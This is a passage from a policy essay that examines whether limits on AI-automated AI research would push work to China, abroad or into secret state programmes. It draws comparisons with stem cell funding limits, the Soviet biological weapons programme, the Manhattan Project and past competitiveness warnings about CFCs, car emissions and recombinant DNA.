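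The competitiveness objection also has a Chinese version, in which America is the careless rival. Lu and Cai (2025), in the Pacific Journal article *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, described American AI policy under Trump as putting innovation first, minimising regulation and stripping out ethics. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. In his July speech, Xi called on countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" and described AI as a "rare, historic opportunity" for development. Trump's refusal to slow down gives Chinese officials the same reason to keep going that Bessent finds in China's behaviour. Lu and Cai still saw considerable room for cooperation on safety, including joint work on risks and crisis management.

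### Follower or overtaker?

On one reading, China is a fast follower that copies what works at the frontier, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, and values political control too highly to leave the technology uncontrolled. Official policy fits this reading well. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, sets its safety proposals within the government's "AI Plus" drive to bring AI into wide use across society, and argues that safety has to be built into that growth.

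Qian adds reasons to doubt that China could pull ahead even if it wanted to. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's abundant electricity can't make up for its lack of advanced chips. Its supposed advantage in data is also weak, because frontier gains increasingly come from the specialised training that follows pretraining. That training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026, and Chinese laboratories still buy much of the specialised material for it. She thinks that American fear of losing the race is driven more by selected examples than by measured capabilities.

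On the other reading, China is cautious because it is behind. A country in that position gains little by restraining itself and loses its chance to catch up, so it would take advantage of a Western slowdown. Amodei expects Chinese projects to "pull ahead" if the democracies slow down by more than their lead. Chinese companies' plans give this reading some support. Z.ai plans to train GLM-6.0 with as little human work as it can, and Alibaba announced in September 2026 that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) similarly said in a headline summary that American AI workers were asking Washington to help pace the race while China had spent the year closing the gap.

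Both readings could be right about different people. The state can sincerely fear losing control of AI while companies race to automate research, because the state has not yet told them to stop. Bessent's claim that China won't pause was accurate in late 2026, when no Chinese rule limited successor training. It is much weaker as a prediction of how Beijing would respond to a shared limit, because the government has the power to impose one and has repeatedly endorsed the principle behind it. An American limit that relied on Chinese companies to copy it voluntarily would have little chance of working, since their investors reward AI self-improvement.

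### Signs to watch for

The risk-grading standard and the broader AI law could provide evidence for one reading over the other. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would be little evidence either way, because Chinese regulators already control what the public sees. A requirement that a named person approve the training of a successor model, including one meant only for internal use, would slow Chinese companies, so a government planning to overtake during a Western pause would have no reason to impose it.

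GLM-6.0 may provide an earlier test. Regulators could require Z.ai to document which decisions people made, or delay the model's release until outsiders had examined how it was trained. If the state instead funded the project without such conditions, it would be backing the removal of people from the process at one of the country's leading developers.

Chinese companies' responses to American delays are harder to interpret. A company that follows American leaders would probably slow down some months after they do, as it runs out of new models to copy. A company trying to overtake them would probably bring forward its largest training runs and move chips to them from serving customers. Anthropic's six-week postponement is too short to reveal either pattern, especially as Google and OpenAI kept going. A longer American pause would be a better test, but Chinese companies might take the lead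 before the results were clear.

Quicker evidence would come from how officials decide which large models Chinese companies may publish, as the export draft will require them to do. If they license models that pass safety tests and refuse equally capable ones that fail, they are using the controls to manage danger. If they refuse any model that might help a foreign competitor, even one that passes, they are protecting an advantage.

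## Would researchers and companies move to avoid the rules?

China's draft export controls would keep AI technology inside the country, while a limit on automated research in the United States raises the worry that the research would move abroad. This regulatory arbitrage is part of the objection's fifth premise, because a rule doesn't bind developers who can escape it by moving.

How easily a developer could escape depends on which parts of its work have to move. The times in this table are rough estimates.

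| What could move | Time needed | What automated research needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model and its code | Under an hour | The model does the work |
| Experiments on rented chips abroad | Days or weeks | Testing ideas and running the agents |
| The country where a product launches | Days | Revenue, but not the research itself |
| The company's legal registration | Weeks or months | Nothing |
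| Researchers and their families | Months or years | Setting goals and checking results |
| A data centre with its chips and power supply | Years | Training the successor |

The location of computing power matters more than the location of scientists, because researchers in San Francisco can direct work on a foreign cluster as easily as on one in Texas. They can also move their models there quickly. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy to another continent in about 27 minutes.

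Large training runs are hard to move because few sites have enough chips and electricity. A waiting period on using a finished model is easier to evade, because a developer could run the model in many rented data centres. If the law covered only research done on American soil, a company could comply at home and immediately continue the research abroad.

### What stem cell scientists did after 2001

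The best-measured case of researchers responding to a national restriction is the limit President George W. Bush placed on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research on 9 August 2001. These cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and scientists usually obtain them by destroying embryos. Federal money could pay only for work on cell lines (self-renewing cultures) that already existed that day. States, companies and charities could still fund work on newer lines, but a laboratory that also took federal money had to keep that work physically separate.

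Many people feared that stem cell scientists would leave the United States. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist in San Francisco, had decided to move to Britain before the announcement, citing political uncertainty. In autumn 2005 Aaron Levine, a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes. He got 365 usable replies from 1,033 people and compared them with 1,029 replies from biomedical scientists in less contentious fields.

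Stem cell scientists who ran laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as laboratory heads in other fields to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), excerpted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006) reports that 34% of the stem cell laboratory heads thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% in the other fields.

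Scientists who get job offers may not move, though, and only about a third of the stem cell scientists surveyed replied. Those who were thinking of leaving may have been more willing to answer. The addresses on scientists' publications give better evidence of moves. They show one rise in departures from the United States, in 2003, which was too small to distinguish from chance and soon reversed.

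Some scientists moved within the country instead. In November 2004, Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research. Among stem cell scientists who changed cities, the share who went to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell back to about 7%. But when Levine asked laboratory heads which factor mattered most in a move, only 15% chose state funding, while 37% chose the strength of the collaborator network. His later study, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, found that permissive policies helped predict which countries scientists preferred, but that China appealed mostly to American scientists of Chinese background.

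### How much work the United States lost

Research can shift abroad without anyone emigrating if foreign teams do more of it. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick looked for such a shift in *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006). They found 132 papers from November 1998 to December 2004 that used or created human embryonic stem cells. American and foreign output diverged after 2002. In their comparison of journals, the papers from 2002 to 2004 included 32 by American teams, 53 by foreign teams and 23 by international teams.

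The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and new American teams were entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones. Owen-Smith and McCormick had no comparison field, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap the policy had caused, and other countries might have caught up without it.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, dealt with that problem by comparing stem cells with RNA interference, a gene-silencing technique that also emerged in 1998 but that Bush's policy didn't cover. They counted how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 landmark papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. If Americans lost ground only in stem cells, the policy was the likely cause.

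American follow-on work fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Follow-on work at the 25 top-ranked universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but work elsewhere had not fully recovered by the end of the study. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 with private money and kept its work apart from federally funded research. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001.

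The drop had already reached 51% in 2001, too early for an August announcement to explain much of it. Furman and colleagues thought uncertainty after the 2000 election might have discouraged scientists before there was any rule. If so, a long political fight over AI limits could itself cause a country to lose some research.

A later study found much less damage. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers in the field from 1999 to 2010. Scientists in the United States accounted for 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. Most of the papers came out after 2003, so the total is weak evidence about the early years, when the field was small and American work was furthest behind. Both studies can be right, because a country can fall behind for several years and still end the decade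 with its usual share.

The recovery may not have lasted. *The race is on*, a follow-up covering 2008 to 2010, found that American publication grew more slowly than foreign publication and then fell in the final year. But the federal limits ended in March 2009, so they probably don't explain the fall.

### What the stem cell case suggests about AI

American stem cell science took about six years to catch up, and a slump that long would erase an American AI lead over China of six to 12 months. But the stem cell restriction withheld money from the government, the main funder of academic biology, so scientists who lost that support had to find another source. AI developers pay for their own research, so a 60-day wait would delay part of it without taking away their money.

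The 2001 policy also left several legal ways around it, including foreign collaboration. Almost 30% of American papers in the field had foreign co-authors, and Vakili and colleagues found that American scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in the comparison fields. American AI companies could similarly use foreign partners if a law applied only inside the United States.

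Vakili and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern in countries with tighter rules, which typically made the research itself illegal. Ten restrictive countries, including Germany, Japan and France, published 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Permissive countries published 37% of the RNA interference papers and 54% of the stem cell papers. The laws may not have caused the whole difference, since public opinion in the restrictive countries may also have discouraged scientists. But the comparison suggests that a strict national ban can reduce research at home for a long time while other countries take over.

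Foreign governments may also treat a restriction as an opportunity. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people called regenerative medicine a strategic field to enter because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue it. This supports the objection, although China already considers AI strategic without an American pause.

### Medical work that crossed a border

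Some people do go abroad to escape a rule. In April 2016, a Jordanian couple had a boy after John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, combined DNA from three people. The mother carried a fatal disease in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, so Zhang's team moved the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, from considering applications for such work, so the team made the embryo in New York and implanted it in Mexico.

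The same year, the American researcher William Halford tested an experimental herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, without oversight from the FDA or an ethics board.

Both projects were small. Each needed only a few specialists and a clinic, the patients could fly in, and one birth was enough to count as a success. But Zhang still worked in New York, so US regulators could act against him even though he had crossed the border. In 2017 the FDA told him that he had no permission to use the technique and should stop marketing it.

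Some AI research is easy to move to another country. Anthropic's AI agents used about $18,000 of computing to research how to supervise stronger models, and a company could rent that much in dozens of countries. Training a frontier model, however, requires a huge industrial site. A rule requiring approval for every small experiment would therefore be the easiest to escape and the most burdensome, while a rule on large training runs would be much harder to avoid by moving.

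### Threats to leave Europe and California

AI companies have several times threatened to move. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety measures for the most expensive models, might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, so the warning was never tested.

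Later laws are a better test of whether companies would move. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the voluntary code that explains how to meet them. Meta refused to sign but continued to operate in Europe. California's SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters in the state.

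Companies have been more willing to withhold products than to relocate. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. The decision denied European users a product, but Meta didn't have to move any researchers or chips.

These cases show that companies make threats while politicians are still drafting a law but tolerate light duties afterwards. They are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a waiting period, which would be a much heavier burden. Suppose a developer would lose six months by moving its main research operation abroad. If 60-day waits delayed its research by 27 days a year, as in the earlier example of three modest jumps, it would take almost seven years to make up the time lost in the move. If each of the three new models instead doubled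 the speed of research, the waits would delay it by about 90 days a year, and it would make up the lost time in two years. Developers would therefore have more reason to leave as AI became better at research.

### Training that did move

The clearest relocation of AI training so far was by Chinese companies getting around American export controls on chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. The Wall Street Journal described an earlier case in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data, then rented servers with Nvidia chips there. The companies didn't have to bring chips into China or move their staff permanently.

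This is good evidence that developers will send training abroad when a rule at home or elsewhere makes it worthwhile. But they went to places that already had the chips, and there is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving training to avoid a safety law.

American developers may soon find it easier to move research abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, though their reasons had much more to do with money and electricity than with safety rules. If a country with a campus of that size chose not to limit automated research, it would be an obvious place for work that American law forbade.

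### Rules that apply abroad

Congress can bind American companies and citizens wherever they work. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some gave up their jobs in China as a result. A waiting period written the same way would bar an American developer from using its new model for research in Malaysia as well as in California.

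A company could try to become foreign, but governments can resist that, as China did with the start-up Manus. An American developer has more to lose than a small start-up, since it would still need American chips, investors and customers.

A government can also attach conditions to chips. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can require a licence before they reach a foreign data centre. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. A future licence could forbid a foreign data centre from hosting research that American law restricts at home.

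Chip controls are weaker when customers can rent chips instead of buying them, as the Chinese companies in Malaysia did. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals would end remote access from China to data centres. To prevent American developers from avoiding the rules in this way, the government would also need cloud companies to know who is renting large amounts of computing power and for what.

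Rules can also apply based on where a company does business. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if it trained the model elsewhere. SB 1047 would have worked similarly. When OpenAI warned of departures, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, pointed out that it would cover companies that did business in California, so moving their headquarters to Texas would not help. This also matters for Amodei's proposals because, according to InfoCom, he wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states could exceed.

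A rule based on sales has an important gap for automated research. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that its duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model used only to design its successor qualifies for this exemption. Under Amodei's proposal, risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release, and regulators could block training in some circumstances. A similar American law would cover internal research that the European one may miss.

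None of these rules would apply to a new foreign company that employed no Americans, sold nothing in the United States and already had its chips. Former employees of an American developer could found one, and AI agents would let them start with far fewer people than a stem cell institute needs. But the founders would still have to get tens of thousands of advanced chips without an American licence, and they would start without the model their old employer was waiting to use.

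## Would limits on companies push the work into secret state programmes?

A government that forbids companies to let AI build more capable AI may still want the results for itself. Its intelligence agencies or armed forces could do the work in secret, and the rule would then hide the research without stopping it. This worry belongs to the objection's fifth premise, and it covers four different things that a state could do:

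| What the state does | Who does the research | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts national security work from the law | Agencies and anyone working for them | A clause in the law |
| Contracts for the work in secret | The companies that the law restricts | A classified contract and staff with security clearance |
| Builds its own programme | Government laboratories | Chips, electricity, money and researchers |
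| Signs a ban and breaks it covertly | State institutes, often with a civilian front | A cover story and weak inspection |

A secret contract usually comes with an exemption, because the contractor needs one to do restricted work legally. Both take little preparation, while a government programme takes years to build. Covert breaches are mainly a danger for international agreements, because a state can only breach limits it has agreed to.

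### The biological weapons ban

The best-documented covert breach involved biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or injure. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme. Officials destroyed the stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the laboratories. Meanwhile, Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere.

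Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, which countries began signing on 10 April 1972, therefore banned the weapons without giving anyone the right to look for them. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

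A few months before the Soviet government signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme. Scientists had previously improved their strains by selection, but now they would use genetic engineering, for example to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Between 40 and 50 institutes and factories took part, along with a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the factories were ready to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the main scholarly history, calls it by far the largest programme of its kind that any nation has undertaken.

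Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and vaccines. It had some forty facilities, a dozen of them major, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. The cover story for local people was that an institute did civilian work, and the one for staff with some clearance was that it developed defences against biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute, that was 30 of the 4,200 staff, according to University of Maryland (2013) lecture slides. Many others probably guessed, and one of the programme's leading scientists later said that only a child could have failed to.

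The cover lasted about 17 years after the signing. Western governments had suspicions, especially after April 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only in 1992, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the full size of the programme became clear only when senior scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, was the first in 1989, and another followed in 1992.

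Even then, foreign governments struggled to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister about it as many as 15 times. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he denied that it existed. Military officials also lied to him and the rest of the Politburo. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, then argued over the terms until 1996 without letting them in.

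Negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention between 1995 and 2001, when the United States rejected their draft.

### Why Soviet officials broke the treaty

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) attributes the expansion mostly to pressures unrelated to the treaty. The programme dated from 1928, so it already had institutes and generals to defend it. The armed forces habitually copied new American military technology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's and saw weapons as a way to get money for it. Colleagues quoted him as saying "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas isn't sure he said it. Officials also had a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

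Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists that the Americans were still developing weapons. Yefim Smirnov, the general who directed the Soviet programme, probably argued that Washington had only moved the work to private companies and universities under secret contracts.

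American officials may have strengthened that belief. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to pass on false messages about a continuing covert programme, and stopped only in mid-1971. However, Leitenberg found no mention of the messages in the Central Committee documents he obtained, which date from 1986 to 1992.

The case supports the objection in one respect, because the Soviet Union signed a limit and then broke it on a large scale. The University of Maryland slides also list the chance to gain an advantage after the Americans had stopped as one of the Soviet motives. But the ban did not move work from companies into the state, because the Soviet programme had always belonged to the state and had expanded before the treaty. The ban mainly made the programme more secret. Zilinskas explains that it was classified even more highly than the nuclear programme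 because it was about to become illegal.

The Soviet Union also gained less from cheating than its planners had hoped. By 1990 it had tested 13 biological agents with their delivery systems, but its stockpiles still held only older strains, and its bombers couldn't carry them to any part of the United States except Alaska. A hidden AI programme might gain far more, because it could use each model to help build the next and could attack foreign computer networks without bombers. Under the assumptions in Fudenberg and Koh's example of a cheating firm, a state that raced unnoticed for two years would build a lead equal to one year of full-speed work.

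An AI programme might also be as easy to disguise as Biopreparat's weapons research. Biopreparat could hide that research behind medicines because both used the same equipment. A state could similarly hide forbidden AI research among a data centre's ordinary work, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

### The Manhattan Project

Research on the atomic bomb moved into an American state programme even though no law stopped companies from working on nuclear fission. Physicists published their findings on fission freely in 1939. The US Army took charge of the bomb effort in 1942 because the weapon might decide the war and no company had a commercial reason to build it. By mid-1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people. Companies such as DuPont built and ran its factories under contract, and most of their workers didn't know what they were making.

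The United States restricted companies' nuclear work after it had built a secret state programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials, which Congress loosened only in 1954. A government that takes over a technology may therefore restrict companies to protect its own programme, whereas the objection predicts that the restrictions come first and lead to the state programme.

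The project also shows how little outside scrutiny a secret programme can have. In 1943 the secretary of war asked Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful military spending, to drop his questions about the project's factories. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The secrecy worked less well against rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the research had become secret and urged Stalin to build a bomb. Soviet spies got inside the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

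A state AI programme would start from a different position, because companies already own the chips and employ the researchers. A government in a hurry would have to take over or hire those companies, which would be hard to do without rivals noticing. If several hundred leading researchers disappeared from public work, that would also be a clue, like the missing papers.

### Exemptions and contracts

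Lawmakers often leave national security out of AI rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor does the work. It does apply if someone later uses the system for civilian purposes. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would not have applied where it strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, left national security uses to a separate memorandum, part of which was classified.

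A waiting period could allow many secret uses without an exemption, because it restricts only research on future models. An agency could use a new model to find weaknesses in foreign networks on the first day of the wait. But if an agency hired a developer to build a better model and the law exempted that work, the developer's staff would bring what they learned back to their commercial projects, and the company would in effect avoid the rule. Lawmakers could prevent this by exempting the use of models for national security but not the training of successors, and by letting examiners with security clearance check classified projects.

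American developers already had close contacts with intelligence agencies in 2026. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and attacks foreign networks. Their job was to adapt the company's Mythos model and support its use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, wrote that the engineers were conducting offensive operations, but it isn't clear that they took part in any. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, which doesn't suggest that the agency was using the model to develop a successor.

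The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which was trying to cut Anthropic off at the time. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that the company refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category that also includes Huawei. By May the department had signed large agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

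This dispute is the closest example from 2026 of a limit on a company pushing government work elsewhere, although Anthropic had set the limit itself. The work seems to have gone to other companies without such a limit, not to a government laboratory. If a law bound every American developer, an agency determined to have the work done would need an exemption or its own programme.

Governments sometimes restrict their own agencies too. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 later in June, after the White House imposed limits.

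### Proposals for a government programme

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI before China. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement. The programme would have combined state direction with secret contracts and left most of the work to the companies. No federal law limited automated AI research at the time, and the commission's reason for the proposal was competition with China.

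Despite its name, the Trump administration's "Super Intelligence Force" is much smaller than a secret state programme. It is a task force with 120 days to write a report, and it will not act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Trump announced on 4 October 2026 that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that Trump had modelled the idea on the Space Force, a branch of the American military.

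The Super Intelligence Force's charter asks it to review AI risks and the reporting of incidents, and to recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Having an intelligence chief among the leaders could make secret work with companies easier to arrange, but the charter doesn't order any.

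### One project or several?

State control could help in some ways. A government can protect a model better than a start-up can, and a foreign government could negotiate with one programme instead of several companies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, found these benefits less certain than they first appear.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on security, but it would also be a more attractive target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. Davidson and Hadshar thought the American government could instead provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them.

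The effect on the race with China is just as unclear. Pooling Western chips could lengthen America's lead, which would leave more time to slow down later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large government project might be slow and less inventive. It would also be harder to pause a project at the decisive moment if politicians had created it to beat China. Davidson and Hadshar guessed that centralisation would intensify the race.

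In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, merging five moderately hostile teams into two cuts the chance of disaster by about half when the teams know one another's capabilities. If state control also raised hostility to the model's maximum, most of that gain would disappear. The benefit therefore depends on whether two governments would trust each other more than competing companies do.

Davidson and Hadshar worried most that a single project would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing, and it would be closer to the president. People outside it would have worse access to advanced AI, since no rival company would be trying to sell it to them. Careful design might limit the danger, but they had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks and balances.

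They concluded that one project would probably be worse than several, but stressed that they were very uncertain. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people who work on the problem estimate. Someone who feared misaligned AI more and dictatorship less could reasonably prefer a single project if it would be more cautious.

Secrecy would make that caution hard to check. METR was able to publish a heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research because the company gave METR's staff access. A classified programme probably wouldn't let outsiders publish anything comparable, and its own scientists would risk prosecution if they spoke out. Soviet officials misled even their own leaders about biological weapons. American intelligence agencies face more oversight, from courts and congressional committees, but few committee members would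 know enough about a secret AI programme to question what its managers told them.

One of the safeguards that Davidson and Hadshar suggested for a world with several projects is close to a sign-off rule. A central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. If such a rule made private development safe enough, it could weaken the case for a state takeover.

### Would it happen without any limits?

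States seem to get more involved as capability rises, whether or not they restrict companies. The Manhattan Project, the commission's 2024 proposal and the NSA's reported use of Mythos all came about without limits on the research involved. More capable models will give governments stronger reasons to want control.

That doesn't mean governments must take over. Davidson and Hadshar argued that a second project can still pay for itself as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of training, contrary to the common argument that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Governments can also get much of what they want through ordinary defence contracts.

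Limits could still affect which route a government chooses. No agency would spend years building a laboratory to avoid losing a few days to a waiting period, but it might well use an exemption that was already in the law. If bigger jumps between models raised the loss to several weeks, agencies would push harder for exemptions. But under a long ban on training successors, companies would stop improving their models, and a government that wanted better ones would have to build them itself or break the ban.

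An exemption could also damage an agreement even if no one used it. Soviet officials could dismiss America's real disarmament by assuming that the work had continued in secret. If American companies had to wait while American agencies did not, Chinese officials would have much better grounds for the same suspicion, and a reason to continue their own research.

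## Have past warnings about lost competitiveness come true?

Long before anyone proposed limiting automated AI research, companies warned that safety rules would hand their markets to foreign rivals, and some of those warnings are now old enough to check. The comparison covers cases with a restriction adopted for safety or security, a recorded forecast that it would make a country or its companies lose their competitive position, and some measure of what followed. Seven cases qualify, including the American limits on stem cell research, which held back follow-on work for about six years. Among the other six, the forecasts are weak in two and the measurements are weak in a third.

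Whether a warning came true can depend on whose competitiveness is meant. ICCT (2017), a research group that studies vehicle emissions, noted that the term can apply to a firm, an industry or a country and that people often don't say which they mean. A company can lose to its competitors while its region or country does well.

### Ozone, cars and engineered DNA

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the main European producers made only modest cuts. When the Environmental Protection Agency considered wider limits in 1980, American producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. It argued that if America alone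 restricted CFCs further, sales would move abroad. The argument was partly plausible, since Europe overtook the United States as the largest producer around this time.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 removed most of that worry. Governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and to stop importing them from countries outside the agreement. DuPont, the largest American producer, had come to support an international limit in 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. By 1996 the developed countries had ended nearly all production, and DuPont and its British rival ICI were selling replacements. The forecast had been reasonable while the rule covered one country, but it no longer held once foreign producers had to switch too.

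In 1970 Congress was about to require carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90% by the 1975 model year. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, warned that the law could stop car production and threaten the whole economy. Production didn't stop, and most new American cars in 1975 had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. But carmakers had won an extra year from regulators in 1973, and Congress later moved the full standards to the early 1980s, so nobody found out what the original deadline would have done.

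Imports did rise from about 15% of American car sales in 1970 to more than a quarter in 1980. The emission limits explain little of this, because imported cars had to meet them too, and buyers wanted smaller cars after oil prices rose sharply twice. Honda met the 1975 limits with a new engine that needed no converter, so the rule may have helped a foreign rival that found a better way to meet it. ICCT adds that other markets tend to adopt similar emission standards later, which shortens the time that one country's industry is alone in meeting them.

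Biologists restricted recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, before any government did. In July 1974, a group of them asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. Most complied until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February. Federal guidelines followed in 1976. That summer, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to renovate for such work, as Cambridge Day recounts. The city then passed what *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) calls the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the United States.

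The council extended the rules to private firms in 1981, by eight votes to one, and made the firms share the cost of enforcement. The Harvard Crimson reported that Biogen, a young biotechnology company planning to open in East Cambridge, had said it would be happy to follow the federal guidelines. Biogen opened its laboratory there in 1982. Alfred Vellucci, who had led the opposition to the research, came to the ribbon-cutting and said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", according to *From Controversy to Cure*. Cambridge is now at the centre of the world's densest biotechnology cluster, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023).

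MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* credits the rules with part of this success. Laboratories are expensive to build, and clear rules gave lenders and developers confidence that the city wouldn't shut the industry down later. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and the San Francisco area built a large industry without copying the ordinance. The rules clearly didn't drive the industry away, but it is much harder to show that they attracted it. The forecast in this case is also weak. Economists would usually expect firms to prefer a city without such rules, but nobody seems to have recorded a measurable prediction that they would avoid Cambridge.

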